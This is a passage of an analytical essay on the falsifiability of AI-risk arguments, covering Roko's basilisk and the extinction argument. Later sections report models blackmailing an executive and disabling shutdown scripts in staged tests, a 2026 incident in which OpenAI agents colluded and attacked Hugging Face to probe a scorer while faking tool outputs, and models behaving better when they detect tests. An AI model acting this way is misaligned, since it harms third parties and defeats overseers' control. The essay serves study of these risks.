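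The user estimated that perhaps one person in 10,000 ever asks this question if the world is what it seems, but nearly everyone does if the universe is full of simulated people asking it. By this calculation, you are about 10,000 times more likely to ask it in the simulated case.

That ratio is less impressive than it looks, because the user designed the simulated world to make the observation probable. Someone who gave such a world a probability of one in a billion would now give it one in 100,000. The same factor of 10,000 applies to a universe full of simulated people who are thinking about the basilisk and whom the AI will punish for answering *yes*, so the calculation gives no reason to answer either way. The user also wondered whether the calculation was valid, since it depends, like the simulation argument, on disputed rules for reasoning about which observer you are.

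### AIs with opposite demands

Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and they would give up only something finite. Critics answered that there might be other gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. The same objection applies to Roko's argument.

Let *p* be the probability of an AI that punishes people who didn't help, and *q* the probability of one that punishes people who did. If the punishments are equally bad, call the loss *S*, and let *c* be the cost of helping. Someone who cares only about the expected loss should help if

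(p − q) × S > c

Suppose *p*, the probability that a future superintelligence punishes people for not helping to create it, is 3 in a trillion, and *q*, the probability that it punishes people for helping, is 2 in a trillion. If either punishment is as bad as losing a quadrillion (10¹⁵) dollars, helping reduces a person's expected loss by $1,000. If we swap *p* and *q*, helping increases it by $1,000. Whether to help therefore depends on which probability is larger, and no available evidence could show that for two such numbers.

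One can easily imagine AIs that would instead punish people for helping to create them. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer hates humanity for creating it. An AI that valued caution might blame those who rushed its development, and one that wanted to discourage blackmail might penalise those who gave in to it. Some people have feared punishment for helping. Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a group known as the Zizians, wrote on her blog that she had come to believe unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world.

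Defenders can answer that an AI that punishes those who didn't help is more likely to be built than one that punishes its own builders, because the first threat encourages people to build the AI and the second discourages them. This is the most reasonable argument for thinking that *p* is larger than *q*, but it assumes that people respond to these threats by helping. If they ignore the threats, neither policy makes its AI more likely, and if they respond like Roko, the argument supports the opposite conclusion.

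Roko later accepted the objection himself. In 2020 he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and said both have the problem of many gods.

### What anyone could test

The central claim of Roko's basilisk, that a future AI will punish people, can't be tested today because no observation made now would be more probable if the claim were true than if it were false. By definition the AI sends no message, and people's fear of it is the same either way. People alive when the AI arrives could observe what it does, but by then it may be too late to act on the answer.

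Parts of the argument can be studied. Researchers can write simple programs that read each other's code, let one of them make threats, and see whether a program that reasons well ever gives in. If someone proved that consistently refusing always does at least as well as giving in, the fifth premise would fail for every AI able to follow the proof. Researchers can also examine what goals AI systems acquire in training, which is relevant to the first two premises.

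People sometimes confuse Roko's claim with a causal one, that belief in the basilisk might lead some people to work on AI or give money to it, and so make a superintelligence arrive sooner. The philosopher Nick Land coined the word "hyperstition" for an idea that becomes real through its own influence, and some writers have applied it to the basilisk. Surveys and experiments could determine whether the belief has this effect, because the question is about human behaviour.

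The evidence so far is thin. In the 2016 survey, people who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. Their donations came to $6,601, about 5% of the total and roughly proportional to their share of respondents. The analyst suspected that people capable of worrying about the basilisk already worried about AI in general and donated for that reason. He also warned that one person lying about their donations could distort the figures. One commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* doubted that the idea had changed anyone's investments. He had met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for projects that made its existence more likely, but neither had got the idea from the basilisk.

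A better study would record what people did before and after they heard the argument, or show it to a randomly chosen group and not to others. The randomized experiment would mean frightening people on purpose, which an ethics board might not allow. It could also show the opposite effect, if the argument led more people to oppose building a superintelligence than to help build one.

Even a large effect would not support the acausal claim. If villagers dig a well because they fear a ghost, the well is not evidence that the ghost exists. Similarly, people's fear might bring an AI into existence, but once it existed, the AI would still gain nothing by punishing those who had not helped build it.

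### Pascal's wager and implicit religion

In both Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk, a person is supposed to accept a definite loss now to avoid a huge penalty that nobody can verify. Pascal's penalty is infinite, so any probability above zero seems enough to justify the loss, but Roko's is finite, so a small enough probability makes it negligible. People also can't affect whether God exists, but Roko's AI will exist only if they build it, so they could escape the threat completely by agreeing not to.

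In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, in which people who consider themselves secular hold commitments that take a religious form. In the story, the superintelligence knows what people did, judges them after death and punishes those who knew the truth and failed to act on it. The story interests Singler because it appeared among people who openly derided religion and wanted to perfect human reason. Earlier, in *dont read this post* (2016), she said she wanted to examine how forums like LessWrong draw a moral boundary between the religious and the secular, and would not debate whether the argument was valid.

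Her comparison may help explain why people remember the story and why it upset some of them, but it doesn't count against the argument, since a claim can resemble a religious one and still be true. Bensinger also thinks the resemblance misled outsiders, who interpreted an unfamiliar argument as the most similar religious idea. RationalWiki's editors encourage this reading by suggesting that readers replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". The substitution is funny and sometimes apt, but unlike most people who pray to a god, Roko argued that nobody should create the AI.

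## Whether the argument for extinction by superintelligence is unfalsifiable

The extinction argument is a chain of claims, some of which are much easier to test than others. Critics often call the argument unfalsifiable as if it were a single claim.

### Four premises

Yudkowsky and Soares argue largely through parables and analogies in their 2025 book, so readers have to work out the premises for themselves. S.K., a LessWrong user who defends the book, has summarised it chapter by chapter. Together with the passages that critics quote, the summary suggests an argument roughly like this:

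1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Training with methods like today's does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
3. Most other goals would give a superintelligence reasons to gain power and to remove anyone in its way.
4. If the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, people will get no chance to correct the mistake.

The second premise is about how developers make these systems. They use gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's numerical parameters so that its outputs score better on some measure. The developers choose the measure but don't write the motives that form inside the network. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who love ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. They conclude that the preferences of a mature AI will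 be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly different from ours.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a more cautious version of the argument. It starts from a different difficulty, that people can't say precisely what they want. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, and then he couldn't eat. So an AI could be dangerous even if training gave it the goal its developers wrote down. It would also probably adopt instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these are useful for reaching almost any final goal. If it could improve its own intelligence, it might quickly become far more intelligent than people. When people noticed the mistake and tried to shut it down, it would resist and probably win.

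Swoboda and colleagues write "may" and "likely" where Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain, so Yudkowsky and Soares need stronger evidence. Their book's claim is conditional, so we can set the first premise aside. To be 95% confident of extinction based on the other three, a person needs a credence of about 98.3% in each, assuming the earlier ones are true (0.983³ ≈ 0.95). Someone who gives each of them 80% ends up at about 51%, which is alarming but far from the certainty in the book's title.

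### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the charge most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work. They ask for a theory that has passed tests on existing systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory of how AIs acquire goals "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences.

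Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that training didn't cover, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's friendly words reveal little about its goals, because its developers trained it to produce them and many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous or she might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the second idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

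Barnett and colleagues' third complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares have always declared their theory compatible with new evidence they failed to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment long before language models existed. According to Barnett and colleagues, they neither foresaw such models nor expected systems this capable to be so easy to make friendly. Popper made the same complaint about Marx's followers.

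These complaints don't fit together very well. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory would "most naturally predict" plots that nobody has seen. If so, the theory makes a prediction about present systems, and that prediction has failed. In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail and cheating on programming tasks, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, so the list supports the opposite conclusion. But if nobody can test a claim, no evidence can support its opposite. Perhaps they mean that the natural version of the theory has failed and that its defenders have retreated to a version that can't be tested. That would be a serious criticism, but it differs from the one in their essay's title.

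If bad behaviour supports Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, its absence would have had to count against it. Suppose, for illustration, that the kind of bad behaviour they list is 90% probable if training produces alien drives, and 60% probable if it is easy to make AIs nice. Seeing it multiplies the odds of alien drives by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A clean record would have multiplied them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so on these numbers good behaviour would have been the stronger evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently say that friendly words are weak evidence, but they can't count unfriendly words as evidence and friendly words as none.

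The cookie comparison is weaker than it seems, because we trust the coworker mainly from knowing a great deal about people, including that poisoners are rare. Nobody has a comparable record of AIs that could have gained from betraying us. The comparison does expose a weakness in the book, however. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that *most* of the goals that could make an AI act friendly would be disastrous if it pursued them hard. The share of possible goals that are disastrous gives the probability of disaster only if training is equally likely to produce each goal, and developers design the training to make some goals likelier than others. They may fail, but counting goals can't show that they will.

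A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the grounds that arguments are evidence too. In this view, if someone can describe how a more capable AI might deceive its trainers, that is a reason for concern even though present systems can't do it. A description of how something could happen does raise its probability from negligible to high enough to be worth investigating, but we need other evidence to say how high it should be.

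### Evolution and gradient descent

Barnett and colleagues also criticize the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains little of the information in a brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, which they think makes it more like the way a brain learns. They also think people mostly turn out as we would expect from their upbringing. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too.

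S.K. replies that upbringing is less reliable than this, and gives extramarital sex as a counterexample. Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that developers don't set the parameters one by one. They choose a fairly simple scoring rule and a standard procedure for updating the network, which together would easily fit into a genome. Developers may therefore be able to change every parameter without knowing which changes would produce a particular motive.

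That reply seems correct, but it shows only that neither analogy settles the matter, so it doesn't support the comparison with evolution. Researchers can instead train a network for a stated purpose and see how closely its behaviour matches that purpose in new situations. This makes the second premise testable for present systems, whatever evidence the book cites for it.

### One critical try

The book's answer to most evidence from present systems depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between before and after. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals. After it, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

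S.K. applies this to the absence of AI plots against people. No existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by attacking. Both sides therefore expect present systems not to attack, and the lack of attacks so far is almost no evidence for either side.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp gap. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it can't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, during which developers could observe and fix problems. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and that OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, noticing faults and patching them rather than by solving alignment in advance.

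This record is evidence that patching works on systems that can't resist it. We can conclude that it will keep working only if we assume that more capable systems will also fail in ways people notice in time. Nobody can test that assumption after the gap, for the same reason that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim there. S.K. illustrates the danger with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which researchers improve one model after another and overlook the misalignment of the model before last. The story shows how patching could fail, but not how likely that is.

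Other critics have named particular moments when people could intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints" argument and collect several versions of it. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building a doomsday computer. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Others have said that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would need them to supply its electricity and chips.

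Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced by any checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence exists. They argue that a superintelligence, which would by definition outdo people at planning and persuasion too, could earn money on financial markets, break into other computers and store copies of itself before anybody tried to switch it off. This is a good answer to Schmidt, but it depends largely on the definition, since a system that people could easily switch off wouldn't count as a superintelligence in the relevant sense. The definition doesn't settle whether AI systems will reach that level suddenly or only after years in which some of them try to resist correction and fail. The dispute depends partly on that question, and people could observe the answer while it was still safe to do so.

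Swoboda and colleagues take more seriously the checkpoint before a superintelligence exists. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. They doubt that people would do either, partly because new models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict. These claims are about companies, governments and present models, so they can be checked against ordinary evidence.

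### Predicting the end but not the path

Barnett had complained before about the lack of predictions. By his account, Yudkowsky answered that end points can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them, which Barnett called a cop-out.

It is sometimes possible to predict an outcome without predicting how or when it will come about. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion billion. A beginner can be confident of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. Yet the physicist's confidence comes from a theory with many other consequences. The same half-life implies that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, which anyone with a detector can check. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth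 can say where in the sky it will be next month. People who are nearly certain about what a superintelligence would do should be able to use their theory to predict something about the systems that come before it, even if they can't predict dates or designs.

Defenders say the pessimists did make such predictions. They expected people to build generally capable AI and expected it to act as an agent, not merely as a tool, when most people expected neither. Supporters on LessWrong illustrate this with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. One person says the fire will grow and kill the dog, and another says it will go out. If the room gets hotter, that is evidence for the first prediction over the second. But it is not evidence against a third person, who also expected a bigger fire but thinks the dog will somehow survive.

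The extinction argument's main opponents today are in the third person's position, since they accept that AI is becoming very capable but deny that this will kill everyone. Critics add that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others made the broad predictions too, and that Yudkowsky expected clever algorithms to matter more than computing power. Other people also deserve some of the credit for foreseeing particular failures. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

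The commenter wanted to show that MIRI doesn't deserve credit for predicting this kind of failure. That affects how far we should trust MIRI's forecasts, but it doesn't weaken the second premise, because the bicycle example is a small piece of evidence for that premise regardless of who thought of the problem first.

### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

MIRI had turned from technical research towards policy when it explained its plans for public communication on 29 May 2024 (MIRI, 2024). Barnett commented that the institute's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the predicted catastrophe, and that their theories therefore appeared unfalsifiable. Commenters on LessWrong then argued over what "unfalsifiable" means.

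One user held that falsifiability is a relation between two theories and is always symmetric. If no prediction distinguishes the extinction argument from its rival, each side could call the other's theory unfalsifiable. Another user objected that sometimes only one of two opposing claims can be refuted. If Jesus returns tomorrow, the claim "Jesus will not come again" is false, but if he doesn't, the claim "Jesus will come again" may still be true.

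The table applies both ideas to two claims about AI. Claim D is that a superintelligence will one day kill everyone, and claim S is that none ever will. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Observation | Probability if D | Probability if S | Likelihood ratio, D to S | Claim it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems behave well this year | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | Neither |
| No such catastrophe within 50 years | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Neither |
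| A superintelligence kills everyone within 50 years | 0.5 | 0 | No upper limit | S |

The user who thought falsifiability was asymmetric was talking about the last column. An observation could contradict S but not D, because D has no deadline. The other user was talking about the likelihood ratios. Any evidence for D is evidence against S by the same factor, so any test of one against the other tests both. Fifty quiet years would halve the odds of D without contradicting either claim.

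Each user was right under their own definition, as one of them noted. The likelihood ratio is more useful for deciding what to believe. Under the stricter definition, only the optimistic claim S is falsifiable, and nobody would survive to make the observation that would falsify it.

The objection does make a good point about vague theories. Suppose an optimist says there is an 80% chance that serious misbehaviour by AI systems will become rarer over the next two years, while a pessimist won't commit herself and says 50%. If misbehaviour does become rarer, the odds shift towards the optimist by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If it doesn't, they shift towards the pessimist by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The vague theory can therefore be tested against the definite one, and the evidence may even favour it. But only the optimist has told us anything about the next two years, and if everybody said 50%, nobody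 would learn anything from the forecasts. Barnett's complaint is fair if he means that MIRI's researchers should risk definite predictions more often. It doesn't show that their conclusion is false, or that his own is any easier to test.

### What a model of extinction would need

If experiments with a superintelligence are too dangerous, perhaps researchers could study the argument in a mathematical model or a simulation. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what such a model would have to include. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" holds that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if something pursued it to the extreme. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The three researchers take no position on whether the extinction-level law is true. Even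 if it is, it implies actual extinction only if somebody can build an AI powerful enough to pursue its goals to the extreme.

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with the example of a rocket. Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because it points at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model of this argument can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, but not if the Moon stands still in it. They look for the equivalent of the moving Moon in the argument about AI and find five requirements for a useful model.

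The builders of a model must at least have tried to make it reasonably accurate. The rules of chess, though a perfect model of the game itself, are a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

The things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, must not be basic elements of the model, because part of the argument is that they are very hard to define. A model in which the AI chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" leaves out this problem.

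The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything around it, because the argument is that it would use the world for resources. Gather Town, an online space for virtual conferences, contains many objects, but they are inert.

Some outcome has to represent human extinction. Crashing in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* isn't enough, even if one imagines that the captain dies.

Finally, the AI needs some way around the restrictions people place on it. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a power-seeking robot whose makers have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that has not been given that order, rub out the chalk, or discover a trick its makers never thought of. A model must allow at least one of these kinds of escape. Kovarik and colleagues say that a model of the Earth built in the computer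 game *Minecraft* could meet the other requirements drawn from the argument and still fail this one.

To prove anything with the model, experts would also have to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some kinds of poker, but not for the real world. Each of the five requirements makes the model more complicated, so a model that met them all might be far too complicated for such proofs. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which increases the danger if it is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that extinction by AI may be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the risk exists.

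They only suspect this, since they haven't shown that every adequate model would be too complicated. They also acknowledge that researchers might split the question into parts and study each in a simpler model. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere didn't need to simulate it, because a calculation about energy was enough. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for AI, and the physicists had well-tested laws about energy to work from, but their success shows that a simple calculation can sometimes establish the limits of a complicated danger.

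### Sorting the premises

A claim can be called "unfalsifiable" for four reasons: no possible observation could test it, nobody can make the observation yet, the decisive observation would come too late, or the test itself might be disastrous. The same reason doesn't apply to every premise of the extinction argument.

| Premise | What people can study now | What would settle it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
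| People can build a superintelligence | How fast AI systems improve | Somebody builds one | Nobody can make the observation yet |
| Training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals | How present systems behave in situations unlike their training | The goals of an actual superintelligence | None for present systems; for a superintelligence, nobody can make the observation yet |
| Most other goals give reasons to gain power | Mathematical models and the behaviour of present AI agents | What a superintelligence does when it could win | The test might be disastrous |
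| People can't correct the first failure | Attempts to correct systems that resist a little | A failure that people can't correct, or one that they can | The answer might come too late, and the test might be disastrous |

Evidence could count against each of these claims, unlike Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago. If somebody built a superintelligence with methods like today's and people were still living alongside it decades later, that would be strong evidence against the extinction argument, especially if its defenders had said in advance by when they expected extinction.

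The second premise could become untestable if its defenders said that every sign of good goals is a pretence that an AI will keep up until it is able to win. Good behaviour would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, as a failed search for the simulators does if they hide every trace. But researchers can examine the inside of a network as well as its behaviour, so an AI would have to hide its goals there too. The pretence would also end at some point, so people could test even this version of the premise, though the test might come too late.

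The third premise depends on what "most" means. A mathematician can define a range of possible goals and prove that most of them favour gaining power. The proof would be sound whatever AI systems do, but it would apply to real systems only if training produced goals from that range in roughly the proportions assumed in the proof. Experiments can help to determine whether it does.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, and its denial is just as hard. Anyone who is sure that gradual correction will be enough is relying on a prediction about systems that could defeat us, and the only direct way to check that prediction is to build such a system. Barnett and colleagues are right to ask Yudkowsky and Soares how they can be so confident, and Yudkowsky and Soares can ask them the same thing. However, rejecting near-certain doom requires less confidence than showing that building a superintelligence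 is safe.

Every entry in the table's second column is evidence about weaker systems, and it bears on a superintelligence only with the auxiliary assumption that findings about them carry over. Researchers can check that assumption one step at a time, by using what they know about one generation of AI systems to predict how the next will behave. Repeated success would make extrapolation more reasonable, but the step to a system that nobody could stop would still be larger than any they had checked.

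## What experiments on present AI and scored forecasts can show

Researchers can test two premises of the extinction argument on present systems. The first is that training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend. The second is that many different goals would lead an AI to protect itself, gain power and deceive its overseers. In 2025 several groups tested these claims in staged scenarios. In July 2026 the behavior of a large group of OpenAI's agents provided unplanned evidence.

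### Staged tests of self-preservation

In June 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment on sixteen models from several companies. Each model handled email at a fictional firm and read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the firm's, the models almost never tried blackmail.

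The result is evidence against the view that developers had already trained such behaviour out of their models. It is less useful for deciding between Yudkowsky and Soares, who count blackmail as a sign of alien drives, and Barnett and colleagues, who call it a human vice and say that such behaviour is rare. The behaviour could still be rare despite the 96% rate, because Anthropic's researchers had left the model almost no other way to avoid replacement.

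Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested a simpler situation the same year. While working through a list of maths problems, a model received a warning that the computer would shut down before it had finished. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the program in 7 of 100.

The model might have interfered with the shutdown to protect itself or to finish its work under unclear orders. Two researchers at Google DeepMind tested these explanations by adding a statement that the shutdown took priority over the task. If the model had been protecting itself, the statement should have made little difference, but the interference stopped. Palisade later found that some newer models sometimes interfered despite clear instructions, and did so more often when the wording suggested that they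 would never run again. Unclear orders therefore explain the original result better than the later ones.

### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July 2026 incident. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and set up a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest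 were the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the permitted weakness. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they could work out the answers. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their records and reject any answer obtained in a forbidden way. Their next goal was to learn how the scorer worked, and some thought Hugging Face might have clues.

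METR concluded that this was the main motive, ahead of stealing answers. Its evidence comes from the reasoning the models write out before they act. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't check these classifications in detail. The agents were also mistaken, because OpenAI hadn't switched on any such inspection. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

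Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack took part in it. METR describes one that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that did. Ethical objections occasionally had some effect. When one agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

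### What the rival theories would have predicted

The incident is strong evidence that training can produce a system that understands a restriction and breaks it to get a better score. Anyone who thought present methods reliably prevent this should be much less confident now. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that training instils unintended goals makes this behaviour likely.

The attack is also consistent with a much less alarming theory. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks have precedents in present systems. One of their examples was reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The attack was reward hacking on a far larger scale. It fits less well with their remark that harmful behaviour is rare, though that depends on which agents we count. Nearly all the board's established users joined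 in, but they were a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This fits most of what METR found, but some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One agreed to an experiment that would end its run permanently if it failed. An agent trying only to complete its own task wouldn't do that. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior, but METR didn't investigate that possibility.

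These sacrifices are also evidence against the idea that the agents valued survival for its own sake. They are much weaker evidence against the extinction argument, in which an AI would protect itself as a means to its goals, because an agent whose goal is a group's success can have good reason to sacrifice itself.

The evidence on deception is mixed. Agents faked tool outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, and all of these fakes were apparently small tests. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and they often discussed getting past automated security checks, but they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

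Suppose that agents plotting against humans would write about hiding from them 70% of the time, and that agents intent only on passing a test would do so 20% of the time. Finding no such writing would multiply the odds of a plot by 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If the search missed half of the cases, the factor would be 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72, which is weaker evidence against a plot. METR had reason to worry about missed cases because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

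OpenAI also limited the period METR could investigate and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is. According to a machine-written summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. The summary also says that about 25 of the 44 incidents in the report involved deception, and that in five the agent's actions could have fooled users even on closer review. Those incidents came to light because something went wrong, so 25 in 44 is not the rate at which AI systems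 deceive people in ordinary use.

### Anecdotes and missing controls

In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers reported that chimpanzees had learned to sign and to combine signs in new ways. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird", which admirers took for an invented name, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that he was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts.

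Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI research. They say researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often lack a control condition, and describe outputs with words such as "scheme" and "want" without a theory to justify them. The human writing used to train a model includes many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. A model that continues such a story may produce output that looks like self-preservation without having any lasting wish to survive.

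This criticism applies more to some findings than to others. Anthropic ran a control condition, and the DeepMind researchers changed one sentence to test a rival explanation, which is what Terrace's critics and followers wanted to see in work with apes. METR counted how many agents did each thing but had no control group. Someone would have to give similar agents solvable tasks in the same environment to find out whether impossible tasks caused the cheating, and compare agents with and without a message board to measure its effect.

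A model can also do real harm while imitating a story. Hugging Face had to shut the intruders out however we describe their motives. Whether a model is playing a role or pursuing a stable goal matters more for predicting what it will do. A model playing a role may stop when the setting changes, while one with a stable goal should pursue it in many settings.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that the known faults of AI models, such as false statements and flattery, are ordinary statistical artefacts. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness". He didn't say what observation would count as an example, so the incident can't strictly refute him. Still, his description fits a model that flatters its users better than it fits agents that divided up work for days and discussed how to mislead a scorer. Proponents of his theory and of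 the extinction argument need to state in advance what each rules out.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

Suppose these beliefs caused the difference, and a later model recognises 90% of tests. Testers would then observe blackmail in 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55% ≈ 11% of runs, although the rate in a similar real situation would be 55%. A model that got better at recognising tests would appear to become safer even if its behaviour outside them never changed. Recognition could also make a model appear less safe, if it treats the scenario as fiction and plays the villain.

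In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. To check whether this awareness affected its behavior, the researchers altered the model's written reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning was changed to state that this was a test, and more common when it was changed to state that it wasn't. So the training worked less well than the drop to 0.4% suggests.

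The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and constantly discussed the scorer. But they also wrote about Hugging Face as a real company outside their task, so their awareness of the test can't explain the attack as play-acting in a harmless simulation.

### What carries over to stronger systems

Today's strongest models are trained the same way, and the next ones probably will be too. If developers reward results and can't check how a system achieved them, they will sometimes reward cheating. Making systems more capable doesn't solve this problem and may make checking harder, so it is reasonable to expect more reward hacking unless developers change what they reward.

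Other steps are assumptions. The agents were trying to pass a test, and as far as METR could tell, that was why they took an interest in Hugging Face. An AI that took over the world would need aims that persisted across tasks. METR did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse under other conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

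Optimists assume that today's remedies will work on future systems, and they can use the remedies for this incident to make a prediction. If patching works as Barnett and colleagues expect, new models given impossible tasks should break known restrictions less often, including in situations the developers didn't train for. If the behaviour disappears in familiar tests but returns in other situations, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

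### Why dated predictions can test a theory

Forecasts can test two theories that disagree about the next few years, and the evidence accumulates with each dated prediction. Suppose one theory gives each of four independent events a probability of 80%, and its rival gives each 50%. If all four happen, the odds in favour of the first theory rise by a factor of 1.6⁴, or about 6.6, even if nobody can ever score that theory's final claim.

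### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

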